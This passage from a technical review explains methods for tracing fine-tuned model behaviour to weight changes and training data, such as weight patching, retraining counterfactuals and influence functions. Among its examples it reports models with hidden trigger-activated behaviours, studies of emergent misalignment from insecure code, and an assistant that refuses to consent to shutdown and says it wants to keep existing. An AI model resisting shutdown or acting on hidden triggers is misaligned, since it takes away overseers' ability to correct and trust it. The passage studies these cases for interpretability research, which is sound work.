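Patching one component at a time fails if two changes depend on each other. Suppose a base model writes "his" even about a princess, and fine-tuning corrects this by changing two weights. The weight a, in an early layer, sets how strongly the model marks the subject as female. The weight b, in a late layer, sets how much that mark raises "her". The logit difference between "her" and "his" is

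m = ab − 1

Both weights are 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning changes them to a = 2 and b = 1.5.

| Weights copied into the base model | Logit difference | Share recovered | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| a | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| b | −1 | 0% | 0% |
| a and b | 2 | 100% | 0% |

Change a makes the model mark the subject as female, and change b makes m depend on that mark, so neither change affects m on its own. The first-order estimates are also zero, because ∂m/∂a = b and ∂m/∂b = a, and both a and b are 0 in the base model.

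Patching in the opposite direction shows that both changes matter. Copying the base value of either weight into the fine-tuned model takes the logit difference from 2 back to −1. Patching into the base model tests whether a change is sufficient for the new answer, and patching into the fine-tuned model tests whether it is necessary. Here both changes are necessary and neither is sufficient. Redundant changes would give the opposite result, with each sufficient and neither necessary, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

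Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this kind of dependence in real models. Zhou let a base model and its fine-tuned version continue the same prompt until they first disagreed about the next token. This gives a single decision with a natural alternative, the fine-tuned model's token against the base model's. Zhou then joined the early layers of each model to the late layers of each, dividing them at about 60% of the depth, and measured the logit difference Y in all four combinations. The interaction is

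C = [Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)] − [Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)]

In the invented model, C = [2 − (−1)] − [−1 − (−1)] = 3, which is the whole gap. If the late changes had the same effect with either set of early layers, C would be 0.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, switching to the fine-tuned late layers raised the logit difference by 2.44 when the early layers were also fine-tuned, but by only 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model. More than two-thirds of the late layers' effect therefore depended on the changes to the early layers, and an investigator who patched only the late layers into the base model would have missed that part.

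Some fine-tuning produces changes in late layers that work without the changes in early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for maths. On maths prompts, its late layers raised the logit difference by 3.43 when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with its own.

Zhou also found that the dependence can differ between models trained to give identical answers. Two sets of models were fine-tuned on the same replies in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One set learned from ordinary requests for each format, and the other from made-up codes such as "::DAX::". The codes raised C by an average of 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the increase appeared with all six seeds. Zhou suggests that the early layers had to learn what a code meant before the late layers could act on it. The increase varied widely, from 3.05 to 9.50 on Qwen, so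 one training run's pattern may not hold for another.

### Early neurons or middle-layer heads?

Sun and colleagues used weight patching to study how models follow instructions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on six instructions such as writing entirely in capitals or avoiding commas.

Following instructions like these takes a whole reply rather than a single token, so they didn't use a logit difference for F. They ran the instruction-tuned model with and without each instruction and averaged the difference in its residual stream to get a direction for that instruction. F was the similarity between a model's residual stream and this direction, measured in a middle-to-late layer. Adding the direction to the base model made it follow the instruction more often, so the direction is related to the behaviour. The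 other instructions in the same benchmark gave directions too weak to use.

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching, which copies a component's activations instead of its weights. Researchers usually copy activations between runs of one model on two different inputs, but they copied them from the instruction-tuned model to the base model on the same input. On the capitals task, activation patching pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in the early layers.

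These results are consistent. Suppose fine-tuning changes only an early neuron, and an unchanged attention head carries the neuron's output to the end of the text. Copying the head's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model could close the whole gap, since they include the effect of the changed neuron. Copying the head's weights would do nothing, because they are the same in both models. Activation patching finds where the new information passes through, while weight patching finds changed weights that can produce it from the base model's activations.

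Further tests on the capitals task fit this account. Removing a few of the heads found by activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons found by weight patching recovered much more. No single early neuron was responsible, but removing a fairly small group of them made performance collapse suddenly. Ranking neurons by their individual scores may therefore understate their combined effect.

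Sun and colleagues also traced backwards from each of the top 20 heads to the 200 neurons that seemed to contribute most to its input. They then checked how many of these neurons had also been found by weight patching.

| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average overlap over 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54% | 37% |

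These are averages over the six instructions. For the best-matching head, the overlap ranged from 38% to 78%. This suggests that many of the early neurons feed the middle-layer heads, but the two lists aren't independent evidence. The tracing, like the first-order version of weight patching, multiplies Δθ by a gradient, so some neurons would probably appear on both lists simply because fine-tuning changed them a lot.

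Weight patching may also favour early layers. A late component patched into the base model receives the base model's activations, so if its change depends on earlier changes, it will look unimportant, like b in the invented model. Zhou's results suggest that this is common. The early neurons' higher scores therefore don't show that the late changes mattered less, though the new behaviour may well start in the early neurons. Sun and colleagues also used a separate measure, based on the model's next-token probabilities, and found neurons in later layers that were needed to turn the instruction into text.

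### From an average to one decision

Sun and colleagues averaged their scores over many prompts, and the overall pattern stopped changing noticeably after about 50 prompts. The formula also works for a single prompt, with F as the logit difference for the decision, but the result needs more careful interpretation.

An average may not describe any particular decision. If a component recovers the whole gap on half the prompts and none of it on the rest, its average score is 50%, which is wrong for every prompt. The share recovered can also mislead when the gap on a single prompt is very small. If the two models' logit differences are 0.1 apart and a patch adds 0.2, the share is 200%, even though the patch hardly changed anything. It is safer to report the logit differences alongside the share, and to say whether the patch changed the model's top choice.

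Shares can also exceed 100% or fall below zero when a mixture of two models behaves unlike either of them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked several open-weight models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The score, d′, is 0 for guessing and negative if a model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The first stage of fine-tuning lowered the score of Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers, from 0.43 to −0.04 on summaries of textbook chapters.

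| Layers copied into the base model | d′ | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0% |
| First layer | 0.73 | −64% |
| First eight layers | −0.50 | 198% |
| All | −0.04 | 100% |

Copying the fine-tuned model's first layer into the base model improved performance on the task, although the full set of changes reduced it. Copying the first eight layers reduced performance almost twice as much as fine-tuning did. Presumably some changes in later layers partly compensate for the early ones.

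Laubrock checked whether mixing layers breaks the model by repeating the experiment on a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether simple factual statements are true. None of the 14 Apertus mixtures scored reliably outside the range of the two original models. This suggests that mixing did not break the models, but they were already good at this task, so small disturbances were less likely to affect their scores. Laubrock concludes that the early layers are enough to carry the change into the other model, but does not conclude that the model computes the difference there.

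### Where in the text do the new weights act?

Ordinary weight patching changes a component at every position in the text, so it can't show at which positions the new weights mattered. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) switched between base and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next. They fine-tuned four models on made-up facts about which actors co-starred in which films, then had the models complete sentences with a co-star's name.

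Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough, and in others both were necessary. So a model may retrieve a new fact when it processes the actor's name, just before it answers, or at both points.

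Activation patching would not easily separate these two routes, because replacing the residual stream at the last token also replaces everything that earlier tokens had already sent there. Switching the weights leaves that information in place. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens, so their results show where the model retrieves the name, but not always why it would choose that name over another.

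*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates processing the prompt from generating the answer. A transformer caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it can attend to them later. Loos and Eberle had one model process the prompt, then gave its cache to the other model to generate the answer. They did this in both directions with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on 12 tasks.

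After fine-tuning taught a model to answer only in German, the base model also answered in German when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. The fine-tuned model mostly stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache. An investigator explaining the German answers should therefore look mainly at how the changed weights process the prompt. The effect was concentrated in a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and chat formatting, which were the same in every training example.

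In contrast, when the task was extracting information from text as JSON, the changed weights mattered mostly while the model was writing. The base model couldn't do this task even with the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model could still largely do it when only the prompt's cache came from the base model.

All the main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. The models depended less on their own caches when the learning rate was higher or when fine-tuning changed all the weights directly. The same behaviour may therefore need a different explanation in a model fine-tuned another way.

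### Describing the changes in words

Researchers can also study what fine-tuning changed without finding the weights responsible. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026, *Delta-Crosscoder*) learned a shared set of directions for the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version, giving priority to directions that differ between the two. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts or a word-guessing game, they found directions that influenced the new behaviour. Such a direction can suggest what to look for, but many different weight changes could have produced it.

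Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) produces answers in plain language. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a base model, each with a known change. They then trained a single LoRA adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter added, would answer correctly when asked what it had been trained on. Only the adapter's weights changed during this training, so it had to learn something that worked for many different values of Δθ.

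In the first test, each copy had a hidden topic that it mentioned only after a trigger. For example, one copy brought up basketball if the message began with a code starting with 432. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A judge model scored how well each answer matched the real topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, DIT scored 4.76 without being given the trigger. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT also did well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

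In the second test, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But neither adapter could perform the other's task.

| Qwen3-4B, average score out of 5 | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
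| No adapter, asked directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues think that larger and more varied training sets would help. For now, someone choosing an adapter would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many behaviours at once, while each of these copies had only one changed behaviour. The hidden-topic adapters were trained only on rank-one LoRA changes. When fine-tuning changed all the weights directly, the Qwen3-4B adapter was less accurate, although the Gemma3-4B adapter still worked well.

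DIT may not read the weights at all. The adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model, so it may simply bring out the hidden behaviour and describe the resulting activations. That would still be useful for discovering what a model has learned, but the answer wouldn't identify which weights had changed or which of them affected a particular reply.

DIT also failed to find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. The researchers suggest that finding the input that triggers a behaviour may be much harder than naming the behaviour. A user who received a strange reply about basketball could therefore learn from DIT that fine-tuning had made the model talk about basketball, but not that the code in their message had triggered the reply.

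## What does retraining without some of the data show?

Retraining a model without some of its data shows how much a decision depended on those data, given the rest of the training data. Removing a whole class of texts can change an answer completely. Removing one document usually has too small an effect to distinguish from changing the random seed, unless the document contains rare information. Most retraining experiments on language models therefore explain general tendencies, and only a few come close to explaining a single decision.

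### Defining the effect of a text

Let m be the logit difference for one decision, D the training data, R the part to remove and s the seed. The retraining counterfactual is

effect of R = average over s of [ m(trained on D, s) − m(trained on D without R, s) ]

A positive effect means that R pushed models towards the answer. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially the same definition for image classifiers.

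Researchers choose R, the data to leave out, in three ways. Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example to test whether the model needed it, given all the others. Random-subset designs train many models on random parts of the data, then compare the models trained on an example with those that weren't, to measure how much the example contributes when much of the rest is missing. Group removal takes out every text of some kind to test whether the model needed that kind of text at all.

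These designs can give very different results for the same document. Suppose a model answers a question correctly (m = 1) if it was trained on at least one of five copies of a fact, and otherwise m = 0. For a second question, m is 1 only if the model was trained on both of two documents.

| Design | Effect of one of the five copies | Effect of one of the two documents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
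| Random subsets, 75% of the data | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| Random subsets, 50% of the data | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Random subsets, 25% of the data | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Removing the whole group | 1 (all five) | 1 (both) |

A copy matters only when the other four are missing from the subset. If each subset contains a fraction f of the data, this has a probability of (1 − f)⁴. *TRAK* (2023) points out that the random-subset estimate is the leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets. With leave-one-out on the full dataset, the measured effect of each of the five copies is zero, although the model would fail without all five. Each of the two documents is assigned the full effect, so their effects add up to 2 even though the answer can change by only 1.

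### How many runs does one document take?

Suppose removing a document lowers the log-odds of "her" against "his" by 0.02, and the log-odds vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. With n runs in each arm (with and without the document), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

0.3 × √(2/n)

For 0.02 to be two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, which requires 1,800 runs per arm, or 3,600 in total. Even then, an effect of exactly this size would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 3,500 runs per arm.

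Using the same seeds in both arms reduces the number of runs needed if the paired results rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, each arm would need 180 runs instead of 1,800.

The effect would also rarely change the model's answer. If the log-odds average 0.3 and follow a normal distribution across seeds, 15.9% of seeds produce a model that prefers "his". Removing the document raises this to 17.5%.

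Repeated runs suggest that seeds matter a lot for individual answers. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that had sudden jumps in training error.

Individual answers were much less stable. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). If four options are equally likely, two runs with that level of agreement give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Someone who trained one model with a document and another without it, using different seeds, could therefore see more than a third of the answers change even if the document had no effect.

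### One passage, followed through training

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, removed most of this noise by making their runs identical except for one row of text. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, one for each combination of eight seeds and four versions of the data. At step 200 of 9,536, three of the versions replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. One passage was about a person mentioned four times in the training text, one was about an invented person, and one was random characters. The fourth version was unchanged. Until then, the four models with the same seed had identical weights.

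Fifty steps later, models trained on one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models trained on the other, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. This is a rise of about 4% in the probability of a typical token, and the improvement appeared with all eight seeds.

By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either effect. For the invented person, the test could reliably detect an effect of 0.025 nats, so one of the original size would probably have shown up. For the real person, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, so a lasting effect might have gone unnoticed. They also tested only one position, early in training, and a passage that appears later or more than once may have a larger lasting effect.

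Inserting a row still changed the final weights a lot. The distance between a model with an inserted row and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The random characters changed the weights about as much as the prose did, so the size of the change did not indicate the passage's content.

This makes it harder to explain why one specific model gave its answer. Because the runs were deterministic, a single pair shows exactly how that model would have turned out with a different row. If one twin writes "her" and the other writes "his", the row caused the difference, and no averaging is needed to show it. But a row of random characters might have had the same effect, and then it would be misleading to say that the model wrote "her" because of what the passage said. An investigator should therefore also try several unrelated replacements. Speck and Shepard's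 results support this, because the largest deviation from the unchanged twins at the end of training was on a passage that the deviating models had never seen.

### When one document does matter

A document is more likely to have a measurable effect if it contains something rare. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model had about 112 million parameters and saw a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. About 100 of the 400 models had therefore seen any given document x, and the influence of x on another text y is

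influence of x on y = average accuracy on y of models that saw x − average accuracy on y of models that didn't

Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The same 400 models provide this figure for every pair of texts, and 96 were enough for a fairly stable ranking of documents by how strongly models memorized them.

For most of the held-out texts, no single training document had more than a tiny effect on accuracy. The largest effects came from near copies. A news report about archaeologists in Israel raised accuracy by 38 percentage points on an identical report in the held-out set. A report about a book by Pope Benedict raised accuracy by 12 points on an almost identical version from another website. A report about a turkey recall raised accuracy by 3.6 points on a differently worded report about the same recall.

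Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the more copies an article had, the less a model's accuracy on it depended on having trained on that particular copy (correlation −0.39). Models trained with and without that copy are both likely to have seen other copies, so each copy hides the effect of the others. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) therefore examines how all training examples influence a text, not just how the text influences itself.

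These results come close to explaining individual predictions, since they can show which document a prediction relied on. However, they are averages over models that were each trained on only a quarter of the data.

Ilyas and colleagues went further with image classifiers. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos. Their measure was the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is a logit difference. For each test photo, they fitted

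predicted logit difference = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the training photos i in the subset

The predicted effect of removing a group is then the sum of its θᵢ. For each of 300 test photos, Ilyas and colleagues used this formula to look for the smallest group whose removal would make models misclassify the photo on average, then retrained without that group to check. Removing 250 or fewer training photos was enough for about half of the test photos, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed that the chosen photos were enough in over 90% of cases.

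This is a good model for explaining one decision because it identifies particular examples without which the answer would have been different. But the formula assumes that the examples' effects add up, and the five-copies example shows how that assumption can fail. The method worked well for these classifiers, but nobody could afford 300,000 training runs of a large language model.

### Why facts survive removal

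*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that grammar is easier to remove than facts, even though far fewer texts state a given fact than use a given construction. The researchers filtered training text to remove particular grammatical constructions, trained new models on the rest and tested whether they still preferred correct sentences. With training sets of 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell to chance or below for every construction except sentences such as "there is a…", which the filter may have partly missed.

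Removing the text that supported particular facts had a much smaller effect. Of the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of web text, the full model could recall only 52 facts that the filtered one could not. For models trained on Wikipedia, the number was 261. The effect was small partly because the models could recall few facts to begin with. The full Wikipedia model answered only 13.4% of the test correctly. The filtered model even did better on some types of fact.

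In each of those 52 or 261 cases, the model was right with the text and wrong without it, but the text may not explain every decision because some answers might also have changed with a new seed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing the seed and removing the text in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.6 million examples, annotated to show which examples state which fact, and selected 50 facts that the model had learned. Models trained on all the data with new seeds got only about 86% of these facts right. Removing every example annotated as stating them lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

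The training data did matter. When Yu and colleagues instead removed examples chosen by their estimated influence, accuracy fell by up to 46%. The annotations had probably missed examples that supported the answers in less obvious ways.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) shows that such support can extend beyond the sentences that state a fact. The researchers continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had tried to remove certain facts. Removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, left a recall score of 30.1%. Removing every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered the score to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's 24.1% before any training on Persian. The researchers think the model had pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. Removing a similar amount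 of random text had almost no effect, so the smaller amount of training text doesn't explain the drop.

A model retrained without a passage can sometimes still complete it word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collected passages that a model could complete this way, removed every training sequence that shared a long enough run of tokens with them, and trained new models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. The new models could still complete some of the passages, in some cases because shorter fragments had remained in the data and in others because the text was predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test on a model with about a billion parameters, and many of the passages that model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate.

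If a retrained model gives the same answer as before, the removed text was not necessary for that answer. The original model may still have learned the answer from that text. For example, a model could have learned a licence from one particular file, even though it could have learned the same words from any of a thousand others.

### Removing a rule without removing its examples

Texts can also affect a decision without containing anything like the answer. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studies models with 11.5 million parameters trained on a small synthetic corpus. The models had to learn that the gender of a name overrides whichever pronoun is more common overall. Some learned this rule partway through training and then lost it. Changing how often gendered pronouns appeared in the corpus could make the rule disappear, and filtering can change that frequency without deleting any examples of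 the rule.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the question of why a model writes "her" after "The princess lost". It suggests that an investigator shouldn't only remove sentences about women and girls. Sentences about men may matter too, because they help determine how strongly the model prefers "his" in general, and so how much evidence it needs to override that preference. The experiment explains when models tend to keep a rule, not why a model made a particular decision, and much larger models may behave differently.

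### Changing a whole subject

Removing groups of documents is most useful for studying a model's tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this method to safety, filtering a model's pretraining data so that safeguards are harder to remove from the published weights. Such an experiment can show what a model is able to do without training on a subject. But if a model trained on the subject gives a particular answer, the comparison shows only that the answer depended on something in the filtered text, which could be any of a very large number of documents.

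In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra synthetic documents about AI behaving either badly or well. The documents about bad behaviour made the models noticeably more likely to behave badly, and those about good behaviour lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

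These results come from adding text rather than removing it, so they show that such documents are enough to change the tendency, but not how much the ordinary discussion of AI in a training set contributes to it. They also can't show which documents led a model to give a particular bad answer.

Studies of emergent misalignment use a form of retraining that takes less compute. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on a control dataset and compare the two models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which have a control with the same prompts but good replies. For those 12, any difference between the two models must come from the replies.

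The insecure code is the exception, because its secure counterpart shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. A difference in behaviour could therefore come from the requests as well as the security flaws. In a second control, the user asks for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, which tests whether the code's context matters.

The measured effect also depends on the test inputs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then measured how often the models gave misaligned answers with and without a system prompt about coding.

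| Model | No coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would conclude that the insecure code had almost no effect. The researchers found the same kind of hidden effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. With the coding prompt, the overall rate rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but the rate on some individual questions went up and down. The overall trend may therefore be a poor guide to why a model gave a particular answer.

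Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating all of training, but it only tests the effect of the fine-tuning data. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) notes that a model retrained without certain fine-tuning examples may still have the same information from pretraining, or may be able to infer it from the remaining examples.

### Keeping the rest of training the same

Deleting a document can change how the remaining training data is arranged. Training software often joins documents into one long stream and cuts it into rows of equal length. If a document is removed, all the later text moves up, so the model trains on different rows in different batches. Speck and Shepard's results suggest that even one changed row can change the final weights a lot.

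*LoRIF* (2026) avoided this problem in a leave-one-out experiment with GPT-2. It trained the model on 1,024 Wikipedia sequences, then retrained it without one of them, for each of 50 sequences in turn. The removed sequence was not replaced, so one batch had seven sequences instead of eight and the other batches stayed the same. The experiment used 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs, and averaged the change in prediction error across seeds for each of 487 other passages. The results are for individual passages, but they are again averages over many models.

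Removing a large group also shortens training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. In another experiment, the LoRIF researchers ranked all 232,585 training sequences by how much each seemed to help the model predict each of ten passages. Removing the top-ranked 25% raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, by 13.1. Removing the bottom-ranked 25% lowered it by 4.2. Both removals shortened training by the same number of steps, so shorter training can't explain the gap of 17.3 between them, though it may account for part of each change compared with the full data.

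Replacing the text instead of deleting it keeps the amount of training the same, but the replacement has its own effects. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, for half the test photos, mislabeling 35 chosen training photos was enough to flip the classification, far fewer than they had to remove. The effect of a text, like a decision, therefore has to be measured against a stated alternative. "The model wrote 'her' because of this story" could mean because of this story instead of nothing, instead of a random web page, or instead of the same story about a prince, and each comparison requires a different retraining run.

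## Can the effect of retraining be estimated without doing it?

The effect of retraining can be estimated for short stretches of training. With a complete record of a fine-tuning run, the best current method predicts almost exactly how an output would change if a small random share of the examples were missing. Estimates for whole pretraining runs have been much less accurate, and methods that use less compute often rank texts in an order that retraining doesn't confirm. These methods can still help researchers choose which texts to remove in a retraining experiment.

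### From a small reweighting to a formula

The basic tool is the influence function, from statistics. It calculates how the trained model would change if a training example were given very slightly more or less weight in training, rather than removed.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, which measures the model's prediction error. Training on N examples looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss J(θ). If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training instead minimizes

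J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, then setting ε to 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. If m is the logit difference for one decision, the chain rule gives the influence of z on it:

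dm/dε = −∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The first gradient shows which changes to the weights would alter the decision, and the second shows which changes would alter the loss on z. The inverse Hessian between them gives more importance to directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, because the weights can move further there. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N:

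change in m from removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The estimate can be checked by hand on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model is a single number θ and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If m is θ itself, the estimated change from removing 10 is ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2.

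The estimate is too small because it follows a straight line, while the true mean follows the curve (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). For removing a share p of the numbers, the formula always gives (1 − p) times the true change, which is 75% here. This error would be negligible for one document in a million, and the problems with large networks have other causes.

### The assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that training reaches a minimum, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upwards around it in every direction. All three hold for an average. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H can be zero in some directions and have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, at a point where the loss may curve downwards in some directions. With a curvature of −1 instead of 1, the estimate for the mean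 would have been +1.5, which has the wrong sign.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, handled this by replacing H with G + λI. G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and the small positive number λ ensures that G + λI has an inverse.

This makes the formula usable, but it now estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model's weights to change the loss on z, rather than the effect of training again from the start. The adjustment is penalized for changing the other predictions or moving far from the current weights. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the effect of this adjustment, but not against retraining. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

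### Making the formula affordable

H has a row and a column for every weight. For the 28 million weights in the small model's 24 matrices, it would have 784 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. It builds a layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

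The full block for an MLP matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 10 million. Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert their combination. The "eigenvalue-corrected" step then measures how much the gradients vary along each of the combination's main directions and adjusts the combination to match.

TRAK instead multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It can also average the results over several trained models.

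Both methods still need a gradient for every training text they consider. An investigator can compute ∇mᵀH⁻¹ once per decision and reuse it for each text, but computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus still takes too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million documents. Documents outside the sample can't appear in the ranking, even if they were important.

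### The shutdown reply

In the best-known example of such a ranking, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, expressing a wish to continue existing and learning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced this reply.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In a separate search of texts that shared words with the prompt and reply, the top passage described a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. These passages share few words with the reply, but all of them are about trying to continue when faced with an ending.

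For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages were at most vaguely related to the subject, but all shared short strings of words with the prompt or reply. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

The ranking is a good reason to investigate whether the larger model wrote the reply because it had read about Hal, but it isn't proof. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the calculation used the pretrained model, so it leaves out whatever fine-tuning contributed. The calculation also covers only the MLP weights and a fraction of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so removing the Hal passage alone would probably change very little.

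The ranking also concerns only the reply as written and doesn't compare it with an alternative. A story about a pleading computer might make many kinds of emotional reply more likely, including one that reluctantly consents. A better measure for this decision would be the difference between the log-probabilities of refusing and consenting.

### Following the training run

Trajectory methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum by following what happened at each step. Suppose an example z was missing from the update at step t, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is η. The weights after that step would differ by η∇L(z, θ_t). Unrolling estimates how every later update changes this difference:

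change in m ≈ ∇mᵀ (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) η∇L(z, θ_t)

Each bracket represents one later training step and has its own Hessian. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step shrinks the difference by 10%, leaving 0.5% of it after 50 steps. If the curvature is −1 instead, the difference grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

If z is in every batch and the curvature stays at 1, the contributions from all the steps add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, which is the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, in the influence function. Unrolling therefore gives the influence function when the curvature is constant and positive and training runs long enough.

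Most unrolling methods approximate these bracketed terms. *MAGIC* instead differentiates through the actual updates, which gives the exact slope of m with respect to each training example's weight.

1. Train the model with all random choices fixed, and keep enough saved states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of m with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back one update. Calculate how a change in the weight of each example in that batch would have altered m through this update.
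4. Convert the gradient into one for the weights before the update, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's contributions.

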